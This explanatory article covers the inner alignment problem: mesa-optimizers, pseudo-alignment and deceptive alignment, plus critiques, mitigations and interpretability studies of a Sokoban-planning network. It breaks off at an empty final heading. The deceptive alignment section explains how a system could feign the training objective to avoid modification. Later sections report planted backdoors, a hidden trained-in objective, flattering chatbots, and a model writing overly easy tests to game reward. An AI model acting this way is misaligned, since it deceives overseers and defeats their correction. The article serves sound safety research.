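# The inner alignment problem: when a trained AI system pursues an objective other than the one it was trained on

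## The base objective, the mesa-objective and the ways they can come apart

The inner alignment problem in AI safety is that a training process may score an AI system on one objective but produce a system that pursues a different one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the problem and introduced most of its vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They focused on the case of a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal that nobody wrote down.

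A machine learning system gets its rules from training rather than from a programmer. Its developers choose a kind of model, usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose a score, such as the share of photographs the network labels correctly or the points it collects in a game. A learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, then runs the network on examples, measures the score and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After many rounds the network scores well, and its developers stop adjusting it and put it to use. Training used the score to set the parameters, but the finished network turns inputs into outputs by whatever computation those parameters encode, without using the score.

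### Being optimized and optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether that computation could include a goal. To make the question precise, they define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies, for those that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. A planning program that compares possible plans and picks the best is also an optimizer.

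The definition concerns what goes on inside a system and ignores what the system's behavior achieves. A bottle cap, in an example that goes back to a 2018 essay by Daniel Filan, keeps water in a bottle very reliably. It runs no search and represents no goal. Some person did the searching, by going through possible devices until one of them held water. The designer optimized the cap, and the cap optimizes nothing. Networks that classify images are in general like the cap: training drove their error rate down, but they do no optimizing of their own. (How well the definition fits real networks is a matter of dispute.)

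A network might nevertheless be more like the designer than like the cap. Suppose its parameters encode a procedure that predicts the results of various plans and selects the one with the best predicted result. There are then two optimizers, the training process (the *base optimizer*) and the trained network (the *mesa-optimizer*). Farquhar and colleagues had already built a network of roughly this sort, TreeQN, which looks ahead through a tree of possible futures before it rates an action. They put the tree search in by hand, whereas in mesa-optimization gradient descent produces something like that search without anyone designing it, because searching helps with the task. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer tunes the base optimizer from one level above, while a mesa-optimizer sits one level below.

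A mesa-optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it implements is a search. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a little agent inside the network.

The *base objective*, which programmers specify, is the criterion the training process uses to select parameters, such as an agent's expected total reward. The trained network has a *mesa-objective* only if it is itself an optimizer, and this is the criterion it uses in its own search. Programmers do not specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training found that produced good scores.

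A system also has a *behavioral objective*, the one it appears to pursue, judging from its behavior alone. Formally, this is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward function from observed actions, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioral objective if one accepts trivial answers, such as doing exactly what this brick does. For a mesa-optimizer the answer should be more informative, since a search that keeps selecting for one thing will tend to push events in a consistent direction. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is an assumption. They thought it reasonable to expect search to produce coherent objectives, but they did not know whether search was necessary or sufficient for them.

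### Daemons and subsystems

The worry predates these terms. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *mesa optimization* traces a similar idea to a 2003 mailing-list discussion started by Wei Dai. The best-known early statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Optimization daemons*, from about 2016. Yudkowsky worried that heavy optimization pressure on a flexible enough system could "crystallize" into a new optimizer with its own aims, as natural selection did when it produced human brains. He called such an optimizer a daemon. He wanted developers to be able to rule out daemons wherever an advanced AI applied such pressure, for instance by knowing that the pressure was too weak to produce one, or by confining the search to a space too simple to contain one.

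Paul Christiano raised a related worry, drawn from the theory of prediction, in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is an idealized method for predicting a sequence of data. It considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. Mark Xu explains in a later restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, that those beings would have a motive to tamper with their own simulation to change the predictions and thereby influence what people do.

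In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) treat the problem as part of subsystem alignment, the task of building an agent whose parts do not work against each other. People who do not know how to solve a problem often search a large space of possible solutions, and a strong enough search may return one that is itself optimizing for something. This gives the designer "two chances for misalignment", one in the objective of the search and one in the objective of the solution it finds. In their example, the outer search selects for pizza, but the inner optimizer may optimize for kneading dough.

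Garrabrant also co-wrote the 2019 paper with four others. It introduced "mesa-optimizer", which names a type of algorithm, to replace the word "daemon". "Daemon" had come out of discussions of humans and evolution, and Hubinger and colleagues thought its anthropomorphic connotations could mislead. In Yudkowsky's illustration, for example, a daemon erupts inside an AI and suddenly takes it over, which sounds like an invasion by a second creature.

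### Outer and inner alignment

What the designers want, the base objective and the mesa-objective should all agree. *Outer alignment* is a match between the first two. Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot want a clean house and reward the robot whenever its camera shows no dirt. If the robot learns to cover the camera, this reveals a failure of outer alignment, because the reward doesn't accurately represent what the designers want. *Inner alignment* is a match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues chose the word "inner" because both objectives are part of the machine learning system, whereas outer alignment is between the system and the people outside it.

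On this account a designer can succeed at one and fail at the other. A system with perfect inner alignment will faithfully pursue a bad score if it has a bad score to pursue. And a flawless score is no guarantee of a good system. Hubinger and colleagues give the case of corrigibility, the property of tolerating or assisting correction by one's programmers. Even if someone found a base objective that would make any system directly optimizing it corrigible, a network trained on that objective might turn out to be a mesa-optimizer with some other objective, and the corrigibility need not carry over. The alternative is to keep mesa-optimizers from arising at all, in which case there is no inner alignment problem to solve. (Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has since objected to dividing the problem in this way.)

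### What training can select for

If one assumes that a mesa-optimizer finds the very best policy by its own lights, two lines are enough to state how the objectives are related:

```
θ*  =  argmax over θ of  E[ O_base(π_θ) ],   where
π_θ =  argmax over π of  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), O for an objective and E for an expected value. The first line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The second line describes the network, which adopts the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective its parameters encode.

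The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line because training scores only the policy. If two networks have different mesa-objectives but act alike in every training situation, they receive the same score, so the score does not favor either one. Developers sometimes also select on a network's internals, for instance by penalizing large parameters, but Hubinger and colleagues describe such selection as very coarse.

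They illustrate the point with a lamp. In training, pressing a button always turns the lamp on after ten seconds, and nothing else does. The base objective rewards light. An agent whose mesa-objective is lamplight will press the button as often as it can, and so will an agent whose mesa-objective is button presses. An observer with access to the reward could tell that the light earns it, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. This timing doesn't help training distinguish the two agents, because training selects agents by their output, and these agents' outputs are identical.

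When the situation changes, the best action under the mesa-objective can differ from the best action under the base objective. The trained network then acts on the mesa-objective, since the base objective influenced it only during training.

An agent might learn to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, this is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 for reaching something red. If the agent then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, it may reliably go to the blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues call this *robust alignment*, meaning that the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in new situations as well as in training. It may instead reliably go to the red objects. This is *pseudo-alignment*, meaning that the two objectives agree on the training data but not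 in all later situations. Or the agent may wander without reaching anything in particular.

An agent that wanders has lost its competence, which is how machine learning systems commonly fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. The agent that collects red objects has kept all of its skill at mazes but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. In a more capable system, this could be much more dangerous than a loss of competence.

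### Kinds of pseudo-alignment

A mesa-optimizer can match the base objective in training for several reasons, and the reason affects what will later break the match. Hubinger and colleagues sort the cases using imaginary cleaning robots. They had no trained systems to use as examples, and they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also said that no complete theory of pseudo-alignment existed.

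In *proxy alignment*, the robot pursues something that goes together with cleanliness in training. Its mesa-objective might be the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again. Hubinger and colleagues call this side-effect alignment, since the clean floor is a side effect of the robot pursuing its own objective. Another robot might aim to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the alignment is instrumental: the robot cleans as a means of collecting dust. This alignment fails once the robot finds a better source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant.

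Both cases fit one condition on a causal graph, where an arrow from one quantity to another means that raising the first raises the second. The graph describes the training environment and includes the base objective and the mesa-objective as nodes. Proxy alignment requires some node X that is an ancestor of both, so that increasing X increases both. Each node counts as its own ancestor, so X can be one of the two objectives. If X is the mesa-objective, the alignment is side-effect alignment, and if X is the base objective, it is instrumental alignment. X can also be a third quantity. For example, if a robot's mesa-objective is the hum of its own motor, vacuuming the floor produces both the hum and the cleanliness, though neither causes the other. Similarly, when the agent in the maze walks up to a red door, it satisfies both the objective about doors and the objective about redness. The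 condition only has to hold in training, and a new environment may contain ways of raising the mesa-objective that don't go through X.

*Approximate alignment* arises because the network has to represent its objective in its parameters and may be unable to represent the base objective exactly. Even the best-aligned mesa-optimizer the network can implement will then have a slightly different objective, and in some situations the difference will affect its behavior.

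In *suboptimality alignment*, a misaligned system behaves well because of some defect in its reasoning or information. Suppose a cleaning robot has the mesa-objective of minimizing the total amount of stuff in existence, and mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is completely destroyed. It cleans diligently and training rewards it, but it will stop if it learns that the dirt still exists. A more realistic case needs no false belief. Suppose a simple strategy for achieving the mesa-objective produces the behavior the designers want, and a complicated one does not. The system follows the simple strategy until it has run long enough to discover the other. In both cases, the good behavior can end because the system's thinking improves, even if its environment stays the same.

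### Deceptive alignment

The robot with the vacuum cleaner cleans floors because doing so fills the bag. A more sophisticated system might score well on the base objective because a good score protects it from modification. Training changes systems that score badly, and a changed system might no longer pursue its current mesa-objective, so scoring well for now serves that objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment* and class it as a form of instrumental alignment.

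"Risks from Learned Optimization" proposes three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a system acts on the base objective during training so that it can pursue its mesa-objective later. First, the mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates, since a system concerned only with the current episode gains nothing by waiting. Second, the system must be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and must have some idea of what that objective is. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training ends or because of something the system does, since otherwise it would have no later opportunity to pursue its mesa-objective.

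Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would favor the long-range objectives that the first condition requires. Their most plausible scenario is a task that itself requires planning from one episode to the next. They find it easier to see how a system could meet the second condition. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might receive data about current AI and learn something about its own situation from it.

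A small example shows why an agent can have an incentive to pretend during training that it pursues the base objective. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. The first two of the five episodes are training, and if the agent makes a wrong move in either of them, training replaces its mesa-objective with the base objective. After that nothing can modify it. The agent knows all this. If it goes to B in the first episode, it will go to A in the remaining four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first episode and B in the second, it also reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its mesa-objective and can go to B in the last three.

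The agent in this example has an easy task because it knows exactly when training stops. An agent that could not tell the episodes apart would do best to choose at random, heading for B somewhat more than half the time. It would then average slightly more than the one visit to B it would get by always heading there.

More training does not obviously help. It might adjust the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. But the system might learn what the base objective is before that happens, and it can then behave as training requires while keeping its own objective. Its outputs would no longer depend much on the mesa-objective, so training would have little to correct. Hubinger and colleagues expect the mesa-objective to be effectively fixed from then on, apart from random drift and any general pressure toward simpler or faster computation.

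## Why training might produce a misaligned optimizer, and what might prevent it

Deceptive alignment and the other kinds of pseudo-alignment can arise only if training produces a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this might happen because hard, varied tasks favor models that search, and a model that searches will probably search for something other than the base objective. They called their work speculative, and critics have since disputed both premises, along with the comparison to human evolution that often accompanies the second.

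### Why hard tasks might favor search

A network doesn't need to learn search to play tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such simple rules to work, and the best programs of 2019 combined learned judgments with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself.

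Their reasoning is that finding good behavior takes work, which can happen at either of two times. Training can do it in advance by tuning habits into the network, or the network can do it on meeting a particular situation. Habits have to serve in every situation, whereas a search only has to find what is best in the present one. A toy model expresses this trade-off in bits, where one bit of work halves the set of policies still under consideration:

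```
x* = argmax over x of  [ (P − f(x)) / N  +  x ],   with f(x) ≤ P
```

P is the total work that training does, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. N is the number of instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy. The finished model does x bits of work in each instance by searching, and f(x) is the work training needs to build a model capable of that. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning built-in heuristics and are spread over all N instances. x* is the amount of search that maximizes the total work per instance, counting both the model's search and its share of the tuning.

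Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 bits and f(x) is x squared. With N = 10, the best x is 5. Building that much search uses 25 bits, and dividing the remaining 9,975 bits of tuning among the 10 instances gives each one 997.5. The 5 bits from search bring each instance to 1,002.5 bits, compared with 1,000 for a model with no search, so search hardly helps. With N = 1,000, a model with no search would get only 10 bits per instance. The best x is now 100, which uses all 10,000 bits and gives each instance 100 bits, all from the model's own search.

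This result depends heavily on the assumption that f does not involve N, so that a search takes the same effort to build however varied the environment is. If f were N times x squared, the best x would be half a bit in both cases, and variety would provide no extra reason to search. Hubinger and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. That is plausible for the search procedure, but a planner also has to predict the results of its plans, and learning to predict a more varied world could well take more effort.

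The model also assumes that instances have nothing in common, though in practice they usually share something. For example, a chess player's habit of protecting the king helps in millions of positions, and training has to instill it only once. Finally, the model assumes that training finds the best split and that the finished system has enough computing power to use it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their simplifications are questionable.

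A bias toward simple solutions could favor search even when the environment isn't varied. Suppose a network trains on a single long maze. A list of every turn would solve it, but a general procedure for finding paths through mazes takes much less space to write down. Training tends to have this bias, partly because developers penalize complexity and partly because neural networks tend to fit simple functions. If the bias is strong enough, the network might learn to solve all mazes after seeing one. Data about people may also favor search, because people plan, and a network that can predict planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan.

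Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on a model's length to encourage mesa-optimizers and penalties on its running time to discourage them. A time penalty rewards working things out during training and storing the results as habits. This effect is weaker when a model has memory, because it can save intermediate results and continue from them. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. Models that write out their reasoning can exceed this limit by reading what they have already written.

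Gradient descent might not find a searching network even if one would score best. It moves by small adjustments, most of which have to improve the score, and a search algorithm may be useless until most of its many parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this the question of *reachability*. They do not estimate the size of any of these effects, so the premise is hard to assess without looking inside trained networks.

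### Why the objective might be wrong

As with the button and the lamp, two objectives can earn the same score. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *unidentifiability*. They conclude that when training cannot distinguish among a large set of objectives, most of the mesa-optimizers that score well will be pseudo-aligned, because only one of those objectives is the base objective.

Training does not select at random among the objectives that fit its data, so the existence of many wrong ones does not mean it will probably produce one. An enormous number of functions fit any set of labeled photographs, and most of them would label new photographs absurdly. Trained networks usually label new photographs well because of their inductive bias, the tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. The number of wrong objectives therefore matters only if there are also reasons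 to think that training favors them.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might favor a proxy over the intended objective. With so many wrong objectives available, some will probably be simpler than the right one. A proxy can also save computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes far less computation. Similarly, if a proxy is linked to a high score in a fairly stable way, training can build in the proxy so that the model doesn't have to work out the link itself. A penalty on computing time therefore discourages search, but where search arises anyway, the penalty favors search for a proxy.

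A system may also become good at pursuing a proxy first and only later, if at all, come to pursue the base objective, because gradient descent tends to add the parts that help immediately. For example, a robot that aims to clean floors by collecting dust needs to know how its movements affect the dust and how the dust affects cleanliness, but the second is no use without the first. Hubinger and colleagues call this argument informal.

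Further training might then correct the mesa-objective, or the system might preserve it through deception. Hubinger and colleagues describe a third outcome, *corrigible alignment*, in which the system learns from its inputs what the base objective is, and training changes its goal to pursuing that objective as the system understands it. They worry that a system with that knowledge would instead become deceptive. The outcome depends partly on whether the system learns the base objective before or after it acquires a lasting goal of its own.

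### The analogy with evolution

Human evolution is the usual illustration of both premises. Natural selection favored genes that spread, and it produced brains that plan. Yet people care more about things such as food and company than about how common their genes are, and some choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that such an outcome is possible, but they do not expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny". They also point out that evolution had a harder task than gradient descent, because it had to specify a brain indirectly, through DNA. Early humans also could not perceive genes, so a person who aimed at genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of genetics.

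Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy much more. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to their book, discusses squirrels, whose ancestors had to survive winter long before they could have understood it. Natural selection could more easily produce an instinct for hoarding nuts than a squirrel that planned its life around reproduction. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sweetness, which accompanied nutrition until people could manufacture sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to instill drives in the same way, and they cite chatbots that flatter users, even users at risk of psychosis. But they also say that training often reinforced flattery. A chatbot that flatters may therefore be pursuing exactly what earned it reward, which would be a failure of outer alignment.

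Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), rejects the analogy with evolution altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. Pope argues that evolution slowly adjusted the genes that shape how brains learn, while each brain did the learning, at perhaps 1.2 billion updates per generation. Until culture could pass on knowledge, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. AI developers don't train systems this way. Pope also argues that ancient and modern humans are two training runs on different data, because a person born today learns from today's rewards. They are not one system trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one, so the difference between them cannot show how a trained system behaves when its situation changes.

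Quintin Pope grants that feedback loops in AI, such as AI systems improving AI research, somewhat resemble the mechanisms he credits for humanity's leap, but he expects a smaller jump in progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, answers that they are the same mechanisms. On inner alignment, Pope says that misalignment is the predictable result of building an inner learner whose objective omits the outer one, and that no sensible developer would do this deliberately. This leaves open the central question of mesa-optimization, which is whether gradient descent might build such a learner without anyone intending it. If Pope is right, evolution provides little evidence about how often that happens, and the first premise needs other evidence.

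In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala questions whether evolution had a single objective to be misaligned with. Pale peppered moths did best in England until factories blackened the cities, then dark ones did, and then pale ones again as pollution fell. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait at a given time, and the favored traits keep changing. Where selection did favor particular aims, such as caring for one's children, people still have them. Contraception did not suddenly separate sex from reproduction, since people had always limited their families, including by infanticide and neglect. He argues that an AI whose developers kept the training criterion fixed should be more faithful to it than humans are to the changing criteria that shaped them.

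The best reply is that human drives have persisted but their results have changed. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only after people understood diseases. A general drive can produce entirely new behavior when knowledge or circumstances change, so an AI could start behaving in new ways without acquiring a new goal. Sotala accepts that behavior may drift from its original purpose in this way, but he disputes that evolution shows it will drift catastrophically far by default.

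Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), looks at the outcome instead. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence commonly turned creatures against reproduction, he says, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that stopped reproducing. A commenter replies that selection does not favor a large total number of gene copies. A gene that slightly helps its carriers reproduce but slightly harms reproduction in the whole species will spread, even if the species dies out as a result. By the standard of relative frequency, people who could have more children and knowingly choose not to are not pursuing evolution's objective. Cannell answers that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. He may be right, but inner alignment concerns what a system aims at,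 and a system with the wrong aim can do well for a long time.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) criticizes the book with an argument that bears on whether goals or concepts develop first. Humans could not have evolved to be motivated by genetic fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn early, from human writing, what helpfulness and honesty are, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Carlsmith notes that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. The lack of a concept also can't fully explain the human case. People have long understood what grandchildren are, and wanting as many as possible would have tracked fitness better than many of our actual drives, but few people live for that. Still, if a model has the right concept before it has any long-range goal, corrigible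 alignment looks more likely than Hubinger and colleagues supposed. Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that AI motives will turn out strange.

### Ways to block the argument

To keep training from producing an optimizer, developers could train many narrow systems instead of one general system. They could also build a search algorithm in by hand, so that learning one would improve performance less. The hand-built search still needs an objective, though, and if the system learns that objective from data, the data may not determine what the objective should be in new situations.

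*Adversarial training* addresses unidentifiability by searching for situations in which a wrong objective leads to bad behavior, then training on them. To identify the base objective, it has to rule out every other objective that gradient descent would reach more easily. If the easier objectives are the ones with shorter descriptions, each extra bit in the base objective's description roughly doubles the number to rule out. Some situations that would expose a wrong objective are also impossible to construct. For example, a deceptive system might behave well until it sees the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor.

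Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), building on a proposal by Paul Christiano, lets the adversary describe a kind of situation, such as one where the factors are known, instead of producing an actual input. An overseer estimates whether the model would act unacceptably in that situation, and training penalizes the model according to the estimate. The method depends on transparency, because the overseer must be able to tell from the model's internals what the model would do.

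*Latent adversarial training* is a practical relative of this idea. The adversary alters the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, until the network misbehaves, and training then teaches it to behave well despite the changes. Sheshadri, Ewart, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this method on five language models with planted backdoors, secret phrases that made them comply with harmful requests. Without knowing the phrases, they removed the backdoors more effectively than with comparable training that left the activations alone. Still, a planted response to a phrase is much simpler than a goal that a system makes plans to achieve.

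Transparency could also work on its own. If developers could read a mesa-objective, they could distinguish two systems that behave identically but have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues caution that developers might have to be better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could find an objective that had been deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained the model on documents about 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score chatbots, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. Four teams that knew nothing of this then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data found the hidden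 objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the training data described the biases in plain English, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such record.

A *myopic* system, whose objective covers only the present episode, does not meet the first condition for deceptive alignment. It may still have the wrong objective, but it has no reason to hide that, so its mistakes appear in training, where developers can correct them. But many useful tasks require planning ahead.

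A Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar proposed a compromise in *MONA* (2025). Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer judges it to be, so later outcomes cannot reinforce it. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA it did not learn this, because success at the second step no longer affected the training of the first. However, the system can learn only those long-range strategies whose value the overseer recognizes.

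MONA shortens the horizon of the base objective, and the experiment concerned a flaw in the reward. MONA removes one reason for training to favor distant goals, but it doesn't guarantee a short-sighted mesa-objective, since a system with distant goals could score equally well at every step. Carlsmith thinks fairly myopic systems could be useful for many jobs, including monitoring other AI systems, but he expects people to want some AIs that pursue results over years.

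## Whether trained networks are optimizers

The arguments about mesa-optimizers matter for existing systems only if training has made some of them mesa-optimizers, and telling whether it has requires a test for optimization. The 2019 definition requires internal search and an explicitly represented objective, and critics soon argued that it leaves out systems that could be just as dangerous.

### What counts as an optimizer

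Under a simpler test, which looks only at effects, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. Daniel Filan's bottle cap passes this test, since the water would spill or evaporate without it. His second example, the human liver, also passes, because a person without a working liver could not earn money, but calling the liver a maximizer of the person's bank balance would be absurd. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the test can also miss a real optimizer, when something else would have produced the same result without it.

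Abram Demski agrees that bottle caps are no cause for worry but thinks the 2019 definition may exclude too much. His *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can try one candidate after another and keep the best, while a control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can correct its course as it senses the target but cannot go back and try another path. The 2019 definition covers only selection, so it excludes a missile that steers by fixed formulas, even one with a simple model of where its target is going. It does include a chess program, which controls the game by searching through moves. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like at some point before they use search for control.

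Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. The definition applies to the system as a whole and does not require a separate optimizer. A computer using gradient descent to find the square root of two qualifies, because it still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where the balls come to rest. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because it does not bring back water that has escaped.

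These definitions classify trees differently. A tree can grow back toward its full size after losing its leaves or even being cut at the base of the trunk, so Flint counts the tree and its surroundings as an optimizing system. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated goals with no apparent target represented inside them. Hubinger and colleagues deny that plants are "trying" to achieve anything, and describe them as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that a planner with a false model of the world may search hard and still fail to bring about anything it searches for. Only the 2019 definition counts such a planner as an optimizer.

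The choice affects where developers should look for danger. If every dangerous system searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it, developers can try to find that objective and read it. But a network that worked like a tree might steadily push events toward an outcome nobody wanted without containing such an objective. Demski thinks this kind of network could be severely misaligned but would not carry out an explicitly planned betrayal. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident of this.

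Matthew Barnett describes such a failure in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). A lunar lander trains on landing pads that lie between two flags and always happen to be red. It learns to follow a short list of rules without considering alternatives, such as firing the thrusters one way if there is red ground to the left and the other way if it is to the right. If the next pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will land competently in the crater. Barnett argues that agents built like this could become very capable, because a rule can call any subroutine, including one that searches for the fastest route to Paris. Even if that search worked perfectly, the agent would go wrong if its rules called it at the wrong time.

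Evan Hubinger replied that such an agent is an optimizer whose objective varies from case to case, and that researchers could read a fixed list of cases fairly easily with interpretability tools. He was more concerned about objectives that change in a feedback loop with the system's own optimization, as he thinks human objectives do. Barnett answered that one could equally describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of giving the outputs its code produces, which explains nothing that the code does not. Barnett seems right about the lander. Read strictly, the 2019 definition might exclude even people, since presumably no part of the brain encodes a single objective that the rest of the brain works to maximize. Hubinger also claimed, though he was unsure, that a system needs optimization to have abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. That claim does not depend on how "optimizer"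 is defined, and the way to check it is to look inside capable networks.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It became very good at the game by learning from reward alone, without a built-in planner or a model of the rules. It also solved more levels when it had time to compute before its first move. This looks like planning, but a large set of learned habits might produce similar behavior.

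Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way a box would next leave each square. The predicted moves formed routes from boxes to targets, and the network revised routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the agent along a different route by altering the activity that represented the original one. They concluded that the network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

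Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had been more cautious in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before it commits to a move, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. But they distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They found no place where the network represented the value of a plan. The effect of extra computing time also did not track how much work a standard search algorithm needs on the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

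*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, then explained much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The team identified 59 of them as *path channels*, which store future moves. For instance, a high number for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. To test this, the team erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and left only what the network could recompute from its current view of the board. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not explain this gap, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

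The network builds its plan from fragments, starting with short stretches of path beside the boxes and targets it detects. Learned weights then extend these stretches a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and favor going straight over turning. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another can replace it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route stays active. Cutting the connections between two competing channels left both routes active.

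The researchers also used this account to predict what a change to the weights would do. The network had trained only on boards ten squares wide, and its paths broke down on much larger ones. Strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a level forty squares wide. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They interpret the numbers in the path channels as learned values. In their reading, targets add value, obstacles subtract it, and the network follows the path with the higher value. The training reward gives 1 point for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and deducts 0.1 for every step. The learned values omit this step penalty. The network still usually takes the shorter of two routes, because a short path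 tends to connect box and target before a long one does. The researchers could make it take the longer route by exploiting this mechanism.

By the 2019 definition, the evidence for search is fairly good. The network holds competing paths at once, discards blocked ones and selects among the rest, which is the kind of mechanism the 2024 study had failed to find. It compares fragments of paths at individual squares, and nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions. But the 2019 definition does not require complete solutions, and the 2024 study's definition of search explicitly allows partial plans.

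The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. The numbers that are supposed to score a path also make up the path, so a high number could mean either that a move is valuable or just that the network is going to make it. The network clearly plans, but it is a mesa-optimizer only on a generous reading of "explicitly represented". It fits Flint's definition more easily, because when the researchers in 2024 forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

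The missing step penalty is harmless here, but it shows how reading a system's objective from its internals can mislead. The network favors short paths because of the way it searches, so a person who read only the values in its path channels would conclude that path length does not affect its choices, and would mispredict its behavior.

### Planning inside language models

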